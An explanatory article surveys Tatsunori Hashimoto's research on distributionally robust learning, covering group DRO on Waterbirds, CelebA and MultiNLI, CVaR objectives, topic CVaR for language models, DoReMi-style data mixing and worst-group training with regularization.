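# Tatsunori Hashimoto's work on distributionally robust learning and group shifts

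## Average accuracy, worst-group accuracy and the aim of the work

Tatsunori Hashimoto is a computer scientist at Stanford University who works on machine learning and language models. With various coauthors, Hashimoto has studied models that do well on average and badly on some part of their data. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, give a clear case. They trained an image classifier in the ordinary way to tell waterbirds from landbirds. It got 97.3% of test images right on average, but only 60.0% in the group of images where it did worst. That second figure is the model's worst-group accuracy. (Shiori Sagawa and Pang Wei Koh share first authorship of the paper, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2020.)

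The team built the Waterbirds dataset to produce this kind of failure. They cut birds out of existing photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the 4,795 training images, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds appear on land. The background is therefore a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the label for most training examples but fails for some groups. The two kinds of bird and two backgrounds make four groups. The smallest, waterbirds on land, has 56 images, so a model could misclassify all of them and lose only about 1.2 points of average accuracy on the training set.

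The team split each kind of bird equally between backgrounds in the test set, so that the rare groups had enough images to measure accuracy. They then calculated average accuracy by weighting each group by its share of the training data. They balanced the validation images, which they used to choose training settings, in the same way. They warn that tuning would be noisier in practice, where validation data are usually as skewed as training data.

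Two existing datasets serve the same purpose. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, of which 162,770 are used for training, and the task is to tell blond hair from dark hair. Hair colour correlates with gender, and the smallest group, blond men, has 1,387 photographs.

In MultiNLI, the model reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Negation words such as "never" are correlated with contradiction, so the smallest group is entailments with a negation word, which make up 1,521 of the 206,175 training pairs.

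### From the average to the worst case

Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimization (ERM), looks for the model parameters θ with the lowest average loss over the training examples, where the loss measures how wrong a prediction is. Two models with the same average loss are equally good by this standard, even if one makes mistakes only on waterbirds in forests.

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) puts a worst case in place of the average. The designer chooses an uncertainty set $\mathcal{Q}$, a collection of distributions that the model might meet in use, and training minimizes the loss under the worst of them:

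$$\min_\theta \; \max_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \; \mathbb{E}_{Q}\,\ell(\theta)$$

The choice of set does most of the work. A very broad set leads to models that guard against implausible distributions at the expense of likely ones. Sagawa and colleagues narrow it to group shifts, in which the proportions of the groups change between training and use while each group stays the same inside. Waterbirds on land might go from 1% of the images to half of them, but they would still look like waterbirds on land. The uncertainty set then contains every mixture of the listed groups, and the problem, group DRO, comes down to

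$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; L_g(\theta)$$

where $L_g(\theta)$ is the expected loss on group g. The idea of building the set from groups is older than this paper. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, had already proposed structural assumptions of this sort, and Sagawa and colleagues credit them with group DRO for shifts in the proportions of labels.

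The highest expected loss over the infinitely many mixtures of a set of groups equals the highest expected loss on any single group, because a weighted average can never exceed its largest term. Suppose a model has an expected loss of 0.2 on group A and 0.9 on group B. If a share q of the test data comes from B, the overall loss is 0.2 + 0.7q. The loss is 0.55 for an even split, 0.83 when 90% of the data come from B, and at most 0.9, when all the data come from B. If two groups tie for worst, mixtures of those two are equally bad, but no worse. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Flexible Sample Queries* (2025) frames the problem as a game in which one player picks the model and the other picks the group weights to maximize a linear function of them. A linear function of the weights always has a maximum at a corner, where one group has all the weight.

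ERM and group DRO can favour different models. Suppose group A makes up 95% of the training data and group B the other 5%. The first model has losses of 0.2 on A and 0.9 on B, and the second has losses of 0.4 and 0.45. ERM picks the first because its average loss is 0.235, compared with 0.4025 for the second. Group DRO picks the second because its worst-group loss is 0.45, compared with 0.9 for the first. Whether the second model is the better choice depends on how likely B is to matter in use, which can't be determined mathematically.

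Another uncertainty set needs no list of groups. It contains every subpopulation that makes up at least a fraction α of the data. The worst of these is simply the share α of examples with the highest losses, and the average loss over that share is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure that also serves in portfolio management. Take ten examples, eight with a loss of 0.5, one with 2 and one with 4. The average loss is 1, and the CVaR at α = 0.2 is 3. An equivalent formula, which Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, use as their starting point, is easier to optimize:

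$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \min_\eta \left\{ \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\,(\ell - \eta)_+ \right\}$$

The plus sign means that negative values count as zero. With the threshold η at 2, only the example with a loss of 4 contributes, and the formula gives 2 + 5 × 0.2 = 3.

### Hashimoto's aim, and the users who leave

On the project page *Distributional Robustness for Uniform Performance*, Hashimoto describes the goal as models that perform well over "all possible subpopulations of a certain size". Such a guarantee does not protect groups smaller than the chosen minimum size α. Hashimoto adds that one can optimize directly for the worst-off group when its members are known, but cost or privacy often makes this information impractical to collect. In a profile at Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centered AI, Hashimoto presents robustness and worst-case performance as a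 way of looking at machine learning in general. An earlier lecture abstract, *Beyond the average case*, applies the same concern to dialogue systems, which rely on stock replies such as "I don't know" and miss the variety of valid human answers.

The same abstract mentions a feedback loop, which is the subject of the first paper in this line of work. Suppose a company retrains its speech recognizer on data from its current users. Speakers with a minority accent suffer more errors, and some of them quit. The next round of data contains fewer of them, so the next model makes even more errors for those who remain. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) models this loop mathematically. In each round, a group gains a fixed number of new users and keeps a fraction of its existing ones that falls as the group's expected loss rises.

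A system that starts out fair can still become unfair over time. In one of their examples, two groups of equal size have the true values −1 and 1, and the system must guess a single number for everyone, with squared error as the loss. A guess of 0 gives both groups the same loss. But if user retention falls exponentially with loss, this balance is unstable. When one group becomes slightly larger by chance, the guess moves towards that group's value and more users in the other group leave, until the guess fits only one group.

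Because the method had to work without group labels, Hashimoto and colleagues assumed only a lower bound α on the smallest group's share. They then minimized the worst-case loss over all distributions within a fixed chi-squared divergence of the training data. At a radius of (1/α − 1)², this worst-case loss is at least as high as the loss of any group above the minimum size, so minimizing it limits the loss of every such group. The resulting objective resembles conditional value at risk (CVaR). It ignores examples whose loss is below a threshold and squares the excess loss of the rest.

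In a simulation with two clusters of points, the minority group's accuracy under ERM fell rapidly after about 300 rounds on most runs. Under DRO it held at about 0.8. In a second experiment, the team trained autocomplete systems on 366,361 tweets, with varying shares of African-American English and Standard American English, and had 1,000 crowdworkers retype tweets using them. DRO raised median satisfaction on the African-American English tweets from 3.7 to 4.0 on a five-point scale, and the share of workers who would keep using the system from 0.7 to 0.85. Satisfaction and retention on the other tweets dropped slightly. This is decent evidence that the objective changes what users experience, but weaker evidence about the feedback loop, because the team assigned tweets to workers regardless of how they spoke and simulated the rounds from their survey answers. A live experiment would have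 cost too much.

### What the training procedure knows about the groups

The 2018 method uses no information about the groups except a minimum size, and Hu and colleagues had found a serious problem with such methods in classification. If the loss records only whether a prediction is right or wrong, the worst-case reweighting puts more weight on the misclassified examples, whatever they have in common. The worst-case error therefore depends only on how many examples are misclassified, so the classifier with the lowest worst-case error also has the lowest ordinary error, unless the worst case has already reached 100%. Under stronger assumptions, they proved a similar result for the smoother losses common in training. Hashimoto and colleagues accept that their bound can be loose, and call their approach unsuitable for high-stakes decisions such as loans or admissions. They also note that outliers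 planted by an adversary have high losses too, and can easily be mistaken for a minority group.

*Modeling the Second Player in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig, 2021) still treats the groups as unknown but changes the adversary, the part of the procedure that searches for the worst distribution, to a language model. The adversary first learns to model the training text, then learns to give higher probability to examples on which the classifier has high loss, while a penalty keeps it close to the original data. The classifier weights each training example by the adversary's current probability for it divided by the initial one.

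They tested this on film reviews in which they had put "so," in front of 95% of the negative sentences and 5% of the positive ones, and on two collections of tweets with labels for toxic language, where the groups combine label and dialect. For comparison they ran DRO over a fixed divergence ball, the 2019 method topic CVaR, which applies CVaR to inferred topics, and group DRO with the true groups. Worst-group accuracies, in percent, were:

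| Method | Film reviews | 25,000 tweets | 100,000 tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 2.2 | 53.2 | 19.6 |
| Topic CVaR | 5.2 | 45.3 | 16.5 |
| Fixed divergence ball | 28.1 | 54.1 | 17.5 |
| Language-model adversary | 35.0 | 69.1 | 30.3 |
| Group DRO, true groups | 67.7 | 74.5 | 55.2 |

The language-model adversary beats every other method that lacks group labels, but on two of the three tasks its score is little more than half the score achieved with the true group labels. When Michel and colleagues used group labels on the validation data alone, to decide when to stop training and which settings to keep, plain ERM reached 34.1% on the larger tweet collection, more than the adversary reached there with no group labels at all.

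Duchi and colleagues take a middle course and consider the worst case over every sufficiently large subpopulation defined by the input features alone. They leave out the labels because labels can be noisy. In a toy regression, 15% of the points lie to the left of zero and follow a clean line, while the 85% on the right are very noisy. CVaR over individual losses mostly selects points on the right with large random errors, which no model could have predicted, and overlooks the neglected group on the left. If one first averages the loss over the possible labels for each input and then applies CVaR, the left group stands out. They can't observe that average with only one label per input, so they assume that it varies smoothly and pool the losses of neighbouring inputs. Their guarantee weakens quickly as the number of features grows, although the method did better in experiments than the theory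 implies.

On COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether convicted people will reoffend, they split people into two groups in seven demographic ways and recorded the error on the worse-served group each time. ERM's error on these groups ranged from 37.5% to 44.6%. CVaR over individual losses raised it on all seven splits, by 1.2 to 7.4 points. The new method, at its better setting, lowered it by 1.1 to 2.6 points on six splits but did not lower it on the split between young people and everyone else. These improvements are small, but the harm from CVaR is substantial, which fits the argument about noise. The benefit was larger on human ratings of word similarity, where ERM's predictions were close to random on about 5% of the test set. CVaR-style training cut the error by nearly half, and the new method cut it further.

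Designers who know more about the data can define the groups more narrowly. *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* (2019), to which Yonatan Oren, Sagawa and Hashimoto contributed equally, infers topics from the text and treats them as the groups. The 2020 work on Waterbirds requires a group label for every training example and, with strong regularization, improves worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points.

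Sometimes the data omit a variable that matters. Obesity predicts heart disease in the general population, but smokers tend to be thinner and to have more heart disease, so a model without data on smoking may fail at a clinic for former smokers. In *Robustness to Spurious Correlations via Human Annotations*, Srivastava, Hashimoto and Liang (2020) showed crowdworkers training examples with their labels and asked them to write, in their own words, what else might explain each label. They converted the answers into vectors and trained the model for the worst case over features and answers together. The trained model uses only the features, so it needs no annotators after training.

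In a test on handwritten digits, a tenth of the training images and all of the test images were upside down. ERM got 43% right, the new method 48%, and the same method with the true rotations 52%. The other test was to predict which police stops in New York ended in an arrest, with training data mostly from Manhattan and test data from Brooklyn. Accuracy rose from 60.5% to 62%. The workers did not know where the stops had happened, but they often mentioned racism or the officers' judgement, which gave some information about the borough. When Srivastava and colleagues shuffled the answers among the examples, the gains disappeared in both tests.

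## Language models for unknown mixtures of topics

Collections of text rarely come with group labels, but they do divide into topics, and people may use a model trained on many topics for only one of them. In *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019) measured how much this can worsen a model's predictions. They used perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per word, where the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next word. A model with a perplexity of 32 is as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose among 32 equally likely words. Their model had a perplexity of 32 on reviews from the website Yelp after training on Yelp reviews alone, and 43 when 90% of the training text was news.

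Part of this increase would remain even if the model learned both kinds of text perfectly. A language model divides a total probability of 1 among all possible sentences, and ERM trains it to do so in proportion to the training data. A perfect model of the mixture would therefore assign only about a tenth of its probability to reviews, which can add as much as ln 10, or 2.3, to the loss on a review sentence. For a ten-word sentence, that is up to 0.23 per word, compared with 0.30 per word for the whole rise from 32 to 43. Collecting more of the same mixture would not remove this part of the loss. Fine-tuning on reviews would help, but it requires knowing the eventual use and having the resources for a separate model. Oren and colleagues wanted a single model that works for many uses.

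### Why single sentences and raw loss fail

They explain their design with a toy language of six sentences, two from reviews and four from news. One of the news sentences is ungrammatical and almost never occurs. Reviews make up 10% of the training text. To put numbers on the example, suppose that the two reviews are equally common and so are the three grammatical news sentences. With α small enough, the possible training objectives lead to these probabilities:

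| Objective | Each review | Each grammatical news sentence | Ungrammatical sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 5% | 30% | almost 0 |
| CVaR over sentences | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| CVaR over topics, raw loss | 20% | 20% | almost 0 |
| CVaR over topics, relative loss | 25% | 16.7% | almost 0 |

CVaR over sentences minimizes the average loss on the fraction of sentences with the highest loss. It fails because the least probable sentence always has the highest loss, so training raises its probability until all six sentences, including the ungrammatical one, are equally likely. Using topics prevents this, because if the worst case can change only the proportions of reviews and news, the ungrammatical sentence remains a tiny part of the news in every mixture.

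Training on raw loss also favors topics that are harder to predict. Even a perfect model of a topic has some loss, called the topic's entropy, because the next sentence can't be predicted exactly. In the toy language, this minimum is ln 2, or 0.69, for reviews and ln 3, or 1.10, for news. Minimizing CVaR on the raw loss makes both topics' losses 1.61, which is 0.92 above the minimum for reviews but only 0.51 above it for news. As a result, news gets 60% of the probability. If training instead measures each topic's loss relative to its own minimum, both topics end up 0.69 above their minimums, and each gets half of the probability.

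### How topic CVaR works

Topic CVaR applies both corrections to real text. Oren and colleagues first find the topics with latent Dirichlet allocation, which infers topics from words that tend to occur together. This method gives each word in a sentence a probability of belonging to each topic, and they assign the sentence to the topic with the highest total. They used ten topics, which gave stable clusters of similar sentences.

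Next they need each topic's entropy, which they can't observe. They estimate it by fitting a bigram model, which predicts each word from the word before it, to each topic and recording its average loss. Subtracting this baseline from the language model's loss gives the relative loss. With an exact baseline, the average relative loss on topic z would be the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the topic's true distribution of sentences, $P_z$, and the model's, $P_\theta$. This is a measure of mismatch that is zero only when the two are identical. If $s_z$ is the topic's share of the training text and $q_z$ its share in the worst case, the objective is

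$$\min_\theta \; \max_{q} \; \sum_z q_z \, \mathrm{KL}(P_z \,\|\, P_\theta) \qquad \text{with } q_z \le s_z/\alpha \text{ and } \sum_z q_z = 1$$

ERM also minimizes a KL divergence, but from the training distribution as a whole, whose entropy is constant and doesn't affect the result. Here the entropy varies by topic, so it affects which topic counts as the worst.

A bigram model predicts much worse than a modern language model, so the baselines are too high. This does no harm if they are too high by the same amount for every topic, because the ranking of topics by relative loss stays the same. But if one topic has many sentences in which distant words depend on each other, the bigram model would do especially badly on it. The topic's relative loss would then look too small, and training would give the topic too little weight.

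Training then alternates between updating the worst-case weights and updating the model. At each step, the algorithm updates a running average of every topic's relative loss and sorts the topics by that average, from highest to lowest. Starting at the top, it sets each topic's weight $q_z$ to $s_z/\alpha$, or to whatever remains of the total weight of 1 if that is less. It then takes a gradient step on the model, multiplying each sentence's loss by $q_z/s_z$ for its topic. This factor is up to $1/\alpha$ for the worst topics and zero for most others.

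Suppose three topics have shares of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 and average losses of 40, 30 and 60, with α = 0.2. (The example adapts a footnote in the paper, where the printed shares add up to 1.1.) The third topic has the highest loss, so it gets its maximum weight of 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. The first topic has the next highest loss and a maximum weight of 0.2/0.2 = 1, but only 0.5 remains. The weights are therefore 0.5, 0 and 0.5, so each sentence in the first topic counts 2.5 times and each sentence in the third counts five times.

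Now suppose these are raw losses and the bigram baselines, invented for this example, are 25, 28 and 57. The relative losses are then 15, 2 and 3, so the first topic is the worst and gets the full weight of 1. The third topic had the highest raw loss, but the model was already close to the baseline there.

### What the experiment found

In the main experiment, every training set contained the same 500,000 Yelp sentences, plus a varying amount of news from the One Billion Word corpus. When Yelp made up 10% of the mixture, there were 4.5 million news sentences. Oren and colleagues tested the models on Yelp alone. ERM did better with 70% reviews than with only reviews, but its perplexity rose sharply when the share of reviews fell below about 40%. Compared with ERM, topic CVaR reduced perplexity by 5.5 points on the mixture with 90% news, and it performed equally well when there was no news.

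This recovers about half of the 11 points lost to the news data. A version that used the true source of each sentence instead of inferred topics did about as well, so better topics would probably not have recovered much more. The team also tested the same models on TripAdvisor hotel reviews, which were not in the training data, and topic CVaR gained about 4 points. This result is more interesting for practice because future text will seldom match part of the training data exactly.

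Both corrections mattered. Without topics, perplexity exceeded 80 for every mixture, far worse than ERM, because the worst-off sentences could all be garbled. Without the baseline, the model was usable but less robust as the share of news grew. The news corpus has higher entropy than Yelp, so training concentrated almost entirely on news.

The user also has to choose α without knowing how much of the training data resembles the eventual use. A wrong choice made results 2 to 3 points worse. On these data, the most cautious setting, 0.2, was only 2 points worse than ERM when the training data were all reviews, and it beat ERM when reviews were rare.

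The models were small by later standards, and nearly all the evidence comes from one pair of corpora. The team chose the learning rate, batch size and length of training by tuning an ERM model on Yelp, which is also the main test. Every model trained on 30,000 batches of 500 sentences, so the ERM model processed about 1.5 million review sentences when reviews made up 10% of the data, compared with 15 million when it trained only on reviews. Some of the harm from adding news may therefore come from less training on reviews.

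Topic CVaR also became unstable at small α. To stabilize it, Oren and colleagues never set α below 0.2, gave every sentence a weight of at least 0.1, and gave recent losses more weight in the running averages. If reviews make up a tenth of the data and α is 0.2, they can make up at most half of the worst-case mixture. The formal guarantee therefore does not cover a test on reviews alone, and the 5.5-point gain is an empirical finding.

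### From a robust model to a better training mixture

Four years later, *DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023) used the relative loss to set the mix of training data for large language models. Developers must decide how much text from each domain, such as web text, code or scientific writing, to include in pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text. DoReMi first trains two small models. One, the reference model, trains in the ordinary way. The other trains with group DRO, using the algorithm from the 2020 paper, on its excess loss, which is its own loss minus the reference model's. The algorithm raises the weights of domains with high excess loss. The developer then trains a large model on data mixed according to the average domain weights.

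The reference model replaces the bigram baseline and has the same size and architecture as the second model, so their losses are on a similar scale. Xie and colleagues also tried choosing domains by raw loss alone. This improved accuracy less, which supports the 2019 argument for a relative loss.

They tested the method on The Pile, a collection of text from 22 domains, using models with 280 million parameters to set the domain proportions for training one with 8 billion. Log-perplexity improved on all 22 domains, and on the worst domain it fell from 1.71 to 1.46. The average fell almost as much, from 1.64 to 1.40, so the benefit did not go mainly to neglected domains. Average accuracy on question answering and similar tasks rose by 6.5 points.

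At 1 billion parameters, the model trained with group DRO was worse than an ordinary model of the same size on all 22 domains, but its domain weights still produced a better large model. Xie and colleagues suspected that the robust model did worse because its training used the weights to multiply losses, whereas the large model's training used them to set how often each domain was sampled.

Later comparisons have been less favourable. In *Aioli*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 160 million parameters on six combinations of text sources and compared five existing methods with using equal amounts of each source. None of the five beat equal amounts on all six combinations. DoReMi was better on three, by 0.2 to 0.4 perplexity points, and worse on three, by 0.7, 5.3 and 6.9 points. Their explanation is that DoReMi's update rule implicitly assumes that training on a source affects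 only the loss on that source, whereas training on code, web text or encyclopedia articles also affects the loss on the others. The gaps of 5 to 7 points are large, even though the comparison used average perplexity, which DoReMi does not directly minimize.

Yuan, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting*, compared methods on models with 1 billion parameters. Besides DoReMi and their own method, they included RegMix, which trains many tiny models on different mixtures and fits a curve to predict which mixture will work best. They ran a general test and a specialized one aimed at computer code and company emails. Average accuracies over 13 tasks, in percent, and the computation needed to find the mixture for the general test were:

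| Mixture | General | Specialized | Search cost (10¹⁵ operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set by hand | 45.75 | 37.72 | – |
| Web text only | 47.83 | – | – |
| DoReMi | 47.94 | 38.18 | 2,100 |
| RegMix | 48.22 | 33.15 | 3,070 |
| Yuan and colleagues | 48.50 | 38.35 | 24 |

DoReMi beats the proportions set by hand, but in the general test it is only 0.11 points better than web text alone, a small gain for the computation the search requires. It did much better than RegMix in the specialized test. Yuan and colleagues mainly criticize DoReMi because its weights swing widely during training and take a long time to settle. *Chameleon* (2025) adds that the result depends on the quality of the reference model.

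At least one major open project, the Olmo 3 family of language models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, uses a method like RegMix rather than DoReMi. The method trains many small models on different mixtures and uses the results to predict the best mixture. Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), who describe it in *Olmix*, acknowledge that DoReMi has worked in some settings but note that researchers generally find the many-models approach simpler to implement. They also found that results from models with 1 million parameters, the size RegMix uses, do not reliably predict the results of larger models, which may help to explain RegMix's poor result in the specialized test. They optimize the average over all tasks rather than the worst case.

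The use of topics has lasted better. Xie and colleagues had already suggested finding finer domains by clustering, as in the 2019 work. *Topic Over Source* (2025) proposes setting the proportions of pretraining data by topic instead of by source, and much of the Olmix study is about mixing 24 topics of web text.

Researchers still disagree about whether to scale losses, as topic CVaR does, or to change how often each kind of text appears. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, changing the frequencies gave a clearly lower validation loss. *Beyond Data Schedule* (2026) makes a theoretical case for scaling losses, which it treats as giving each domain its own learning rate. In a linear regression with two domains, separate learning rates achieved a pair of losses that no choice of data proportions could match on both domains with a shared learning rate. Linear regression is very different from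 a language model, so the experimental evidence deserves more weight for now.

Group DRO itself has also been used in pretraining. *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (2026) mainly proves theorems, but in a preliminary trial, a regularized form of the method adjusts the data mixture during further training of a 1.3-billion-parameter model. That trial, too, measures average accuracy across tasks.

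### Reasoning problems grouped by difficulty

*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026) moved the idea from pretraining to reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. In this stage, a model attempts each problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The paper's method builds on the standard algorithm, GRPO, which scores each attempt relative to the others at the same problem.

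They sort problems into ten groups by the model's current pass@8 (an estimate of how often at least one of eight attempts succeeds) rather than by topic or source. A problem changes groups as the model improves. Prompt-GDRO keeps a running average of the training loss in each group and gives more weight to problems in groups where that average is high. A separate method, Rollout-GDRO, varies the number of attempts per problem between 2 and 12 while keeping the average at 4.

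Prompt-GDRO raised pass@8 on benchmark problems from 50.7% to 55.7% for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, from 56.3% to 63.7% at 4 billion, and from 62.0% to 67.6% at 8 billion. These are relative gains of 9 to 13%. Rollout-GDRO gained about as much. The figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they may be somewhat inflated.

These figures are not worst-group results, which Panaganti and colleagues report only in what they call a toy study on MATH, a set of competition problems. Success on a single attempt in the worst group was 33.9% with GRPO, 37.7% with a class-based version of group DRO, and 39.6% with Prompt-GDRO. These results are encouraging, but they come from one small study. The difficulty bins could not be used to measure worst-group performance, because the lowest bin is defined as the problems with a pass@8 below 10%, so pass@8 in that bin stays below 10% however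 good the model becomes.

Their loss also lacks the correction that made topic CVaR work. It is the average GRPO loss in each bin, and it doesn't subtract how well a model could do on those problems. Its KL divergence measures how far the model has drifted from its starting point, whereas the KL divergence in topic CVaR measures how far the model is from the best possible model.

A high GRPO loss also does not always mean that a problem is hard. GRPO scores attempts at a problem relative to each other, so if they all fail, each gets a score of zero and only the small drift penalty remains. This may partly explain why, late in training, Prompt-GDRO put most of its weight on bins with a pass@8 between 60% and 90%, a range Panaganti and colleagues call the model's "reasoning frontier". Concentrating on this range may well train the model efficiently, but it is closer to a curriculum than to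 protection for the group where the model does worst.

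## Why worst-group training needs regularization

A language model always has some loss left, so a lower loss on one topic usually means a higher loss on another. An overparameterized classifier can avoid this trade-off because it is large enough to fit every training example, so its training loss can fall almost to zero in all groups at once. Since losses can't be negative, no other model can then do noticeably better on either the average or the worst-group training loss, and ERM has already solved the group DRO problem on the training data.

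Sagawa and colleagues showed that this happens in practice. They took standard pretrained networks, ResNet-50 for Waterbirds and CelebA and BERT for MultiNLI, and trained them until they fitted the data. Under ERM, accuracy on the training examples was at least 99.9% even in the worst group, but worst-group accuracy on test examples was between 41% and 66%. The groups differed in their generalization gap, which is the difference between a model's test loss and its training loss. For group g,

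$$L_g(\theta) = \hat{L}_g(\theta) + \delta_g(\theta)$$

where $\hat{L}_g$ is the training loss and $\delta_g$ the gap. Group DRO minimizes the largest $\hat{L}_g$. When every $\hat{L}_g$ is already near zero, the worst-group test loss depends almost entirely on the gaps, which group DRO does not directly control.

### Results with and without regularization

The remedy was regularization, which here means any measure that stops a model from fitting its training data perfectly. One such measure is a weight penalty, which adds λ times the sum of the model's squared parameters to the loss. The team raised λ from its usual 0.0001 to 1.0 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA. The other is early stopping. They trained the image models for one pass through the data instead of 300 (Waterbirds) or 50 (CelebA), and BERT for three passes instead of 20. Test accuracies, in percent, were:

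| Training | Dataset | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, group DRO | Average, ERM | Average, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Waterbirds | 60.0 | 76.9 | 97.3 | 97.4 |
| Standard | CelebA | 41.1 | 41.1 | 94.8 | 94.7 |
| Standard | MultiNLI | 65.7 | 66.4 | 82.5 | 82.0 |
| Strong penalty | Waterbirds | 21.3 | 84.6 | 95.7 | 96.6 |
| Strong penalty | CelebA | 37.8 | 86.7 | 95.8 | 93.5 |
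| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 6.7 | 86.0 | 93.8 | 93.2 |
| Early stopping | CelebA | 25.0 | 88.3 | 94.6 | 91.8 |
| Early stopping | MultiNLI | 66.0 | 77.7 | 82.8 | 81.4 |

Sagawa and colleagues write that ERM and group DRO perform similarly under standard settings. That is true of CelebA and MultiNLI, but on Waterbirds group DRO is 17 points better, even though both models classify every training image correctly. This is consistent with the zero-loss argument, which implies that both models are optimal on the training data but not that they have the same test accuracy.

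Regularization without group DRO hurt worst-group accuracy on both image tasks. When a model can't fit every training example, errors in small groups raise the average loss least. With the strong penalty, ERM's worst-group accuracy on the training data fell to 35.7% on Waterbirds and 40.4% on CelebA. Group DRO kept it at 97.5% and 93.4% under the same penalty. The penalty also narrowed the generalization gaps, so most of that accuracy carried over to the test set.

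The penalty did not improve BERT's worst-group accuracy at any of the seven strengths the team tried, from 0.01 to 10, so the MultiNLI result relies on early stopping alone.

Regularized group DRO had modestly lower average accuracy than standard ERM. On Waterbirds, it was 0.7 points lower with the penalty and 4.1 points lower with early stopping. The corresponding drops on CelebA were 1.3 and 3.0 points, and the drop on MultiNLI was 1.1 points. Larger groups can lose more accuracy on other data. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), group DRO raised minority accuracy on one version of a synthetic dataset from almost zero to about 50%, but accuracy on the majority groups fell.

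### Adjusting for the size of each group

Even a strong penalty leaves unequal gaps. In the penalized group DRO model for Waterbirds, training accuracy exceeded test accuracy by 15.4 points in the smallest group and by 1.0 point in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added an estimate of each group's gap to its training loss:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \left\{ \hat{L}_g(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}} \right\}$$

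Here $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group and C is a constant that the user tunes. The square root comes from standard theoretical bounds on overfitting, which shrink at this rate as the data grow. With C = 2, the adjustment is about 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. The small group therefore counts as the worse of the two until its training loss is about 0.23 below the large group's. The same adjustment would have no effect in ERM, because it would only add a constant to the average loss.

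The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, where the gaps were more even across groups, it raised worst-group accuracy by only 1.1 points. At C = 4 on Waterbirds, the small groups did better at the expense of the large ones. The team needed validation data with group labels to find the best value of C.

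Comparing ERM and group DRO under the same regularization overstates group DRO's advantage, because nobody would choose an ERM model with a worst-group accuracy of 6.7%. The team also ran a wider search and compared the methods at their own best settings, including adjustments for group DRO. Group DRO then beat ERM in worst-group accuracy by 28 points on Waterbirds (91.4% against 63.7%), 41 on CelebA (88.9% against 47.8%) and 11 on MultiNLI (77.7% against 66.4%). These gains are the fairest measure of what group DRO adds.

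### The training algorithm

Finding the worst group exactly would require a pass through all the data before every update. The algorithm instead keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group, with the weights adding up to 1, and repeats four steps:

1. Draw a group at random, with equal chances, and then a training example from that group.
2. Compute the model's loss ℓ on the example and multiply the group's weight by $e^{\eta \ell}$, where η is a step size.
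3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Take a gradient step on the model to reduce the loss on the example, scaled by the group's new weight.

Suppose there are two groups with weights of 0.5, an example from one of them has a loss of 1, and η is 0.1. That group's weight rises to 0.5 × 1.105 = 0.553, and rescaling then reduces it to 0.553/1.053, or about 0.525. If the next example comes from the other group and has a loss of 0.2, the first group's weight falls only to 0.520. Over many steps, the weight moves towards whichever group has the higher loss, and the model's updates concentrate on that group until its loss falls.

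Under the 2019 algorithm for topic CVaR, a small change in the topic ranking could move a topic's weight from near zero to its maximum, and Sagawa and colleagues observed instability under some settings. Gradual updates avoid these jumps and add less than 5% to ordinary training time. Group DRO is still sensitive to the random starting point and to noisy minority examples, so *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) uses the same update but first holds the group weights equal for a warm-up period.

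Gradual updates also allowed Sagawa and colleagues to prove a convergence guarantee. After T steps with m groups, take the average of all the parameter values along the way. The expected amount by which this average model's worst-group loss exceeds the lowest possible value is at most

$$\frac{2m}{\sqrt{T}}\,\sqrt{10\,(R^2 G^2 + B^2 \log m)}$$

where R, G and B are upper limits on the size of the parameters, the gradients and the loss. Four times as many steps halve the bound. The proof requires a convex loss, one whose graph never rises above a straight line between two of its points, and the losses of neural networks are not convex. For those, the evidence that the algorithm works is experimental. When the examples come from a fixed training set, the guarantee also covers only the training loss, so it offers no protection against the generalization gap.

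### Why large models memorize the exceptions

The 2020 results show that small groups have large gaps, but they don't explain why a model that fits 56 waterbirds on land fails on new ones. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues studied this in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (2020) by varying model size. Instead of group DRO, they used reweighting, which gives every group the same total weight in the loss.

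On CelebA, they trained a small image network at different widths. The narrowest had a worst-group error of 12.4% on the training data and 25.6% on the test data. As width increased, the worst-group training error fell to zero and the worst-group test error rose above 60%. On Waterbirds, they trained a simple classifier on 1 to 10,000 random combinations of features from a fixed network. The lowest worst-group test error was 26.6%, with 90 combinations, while models large enough to fit all the training data had worst-group test errors of at least 42.4%. Average test error improved with size on both datasets, so choosing a model by average error alone would have favored the larger ones.

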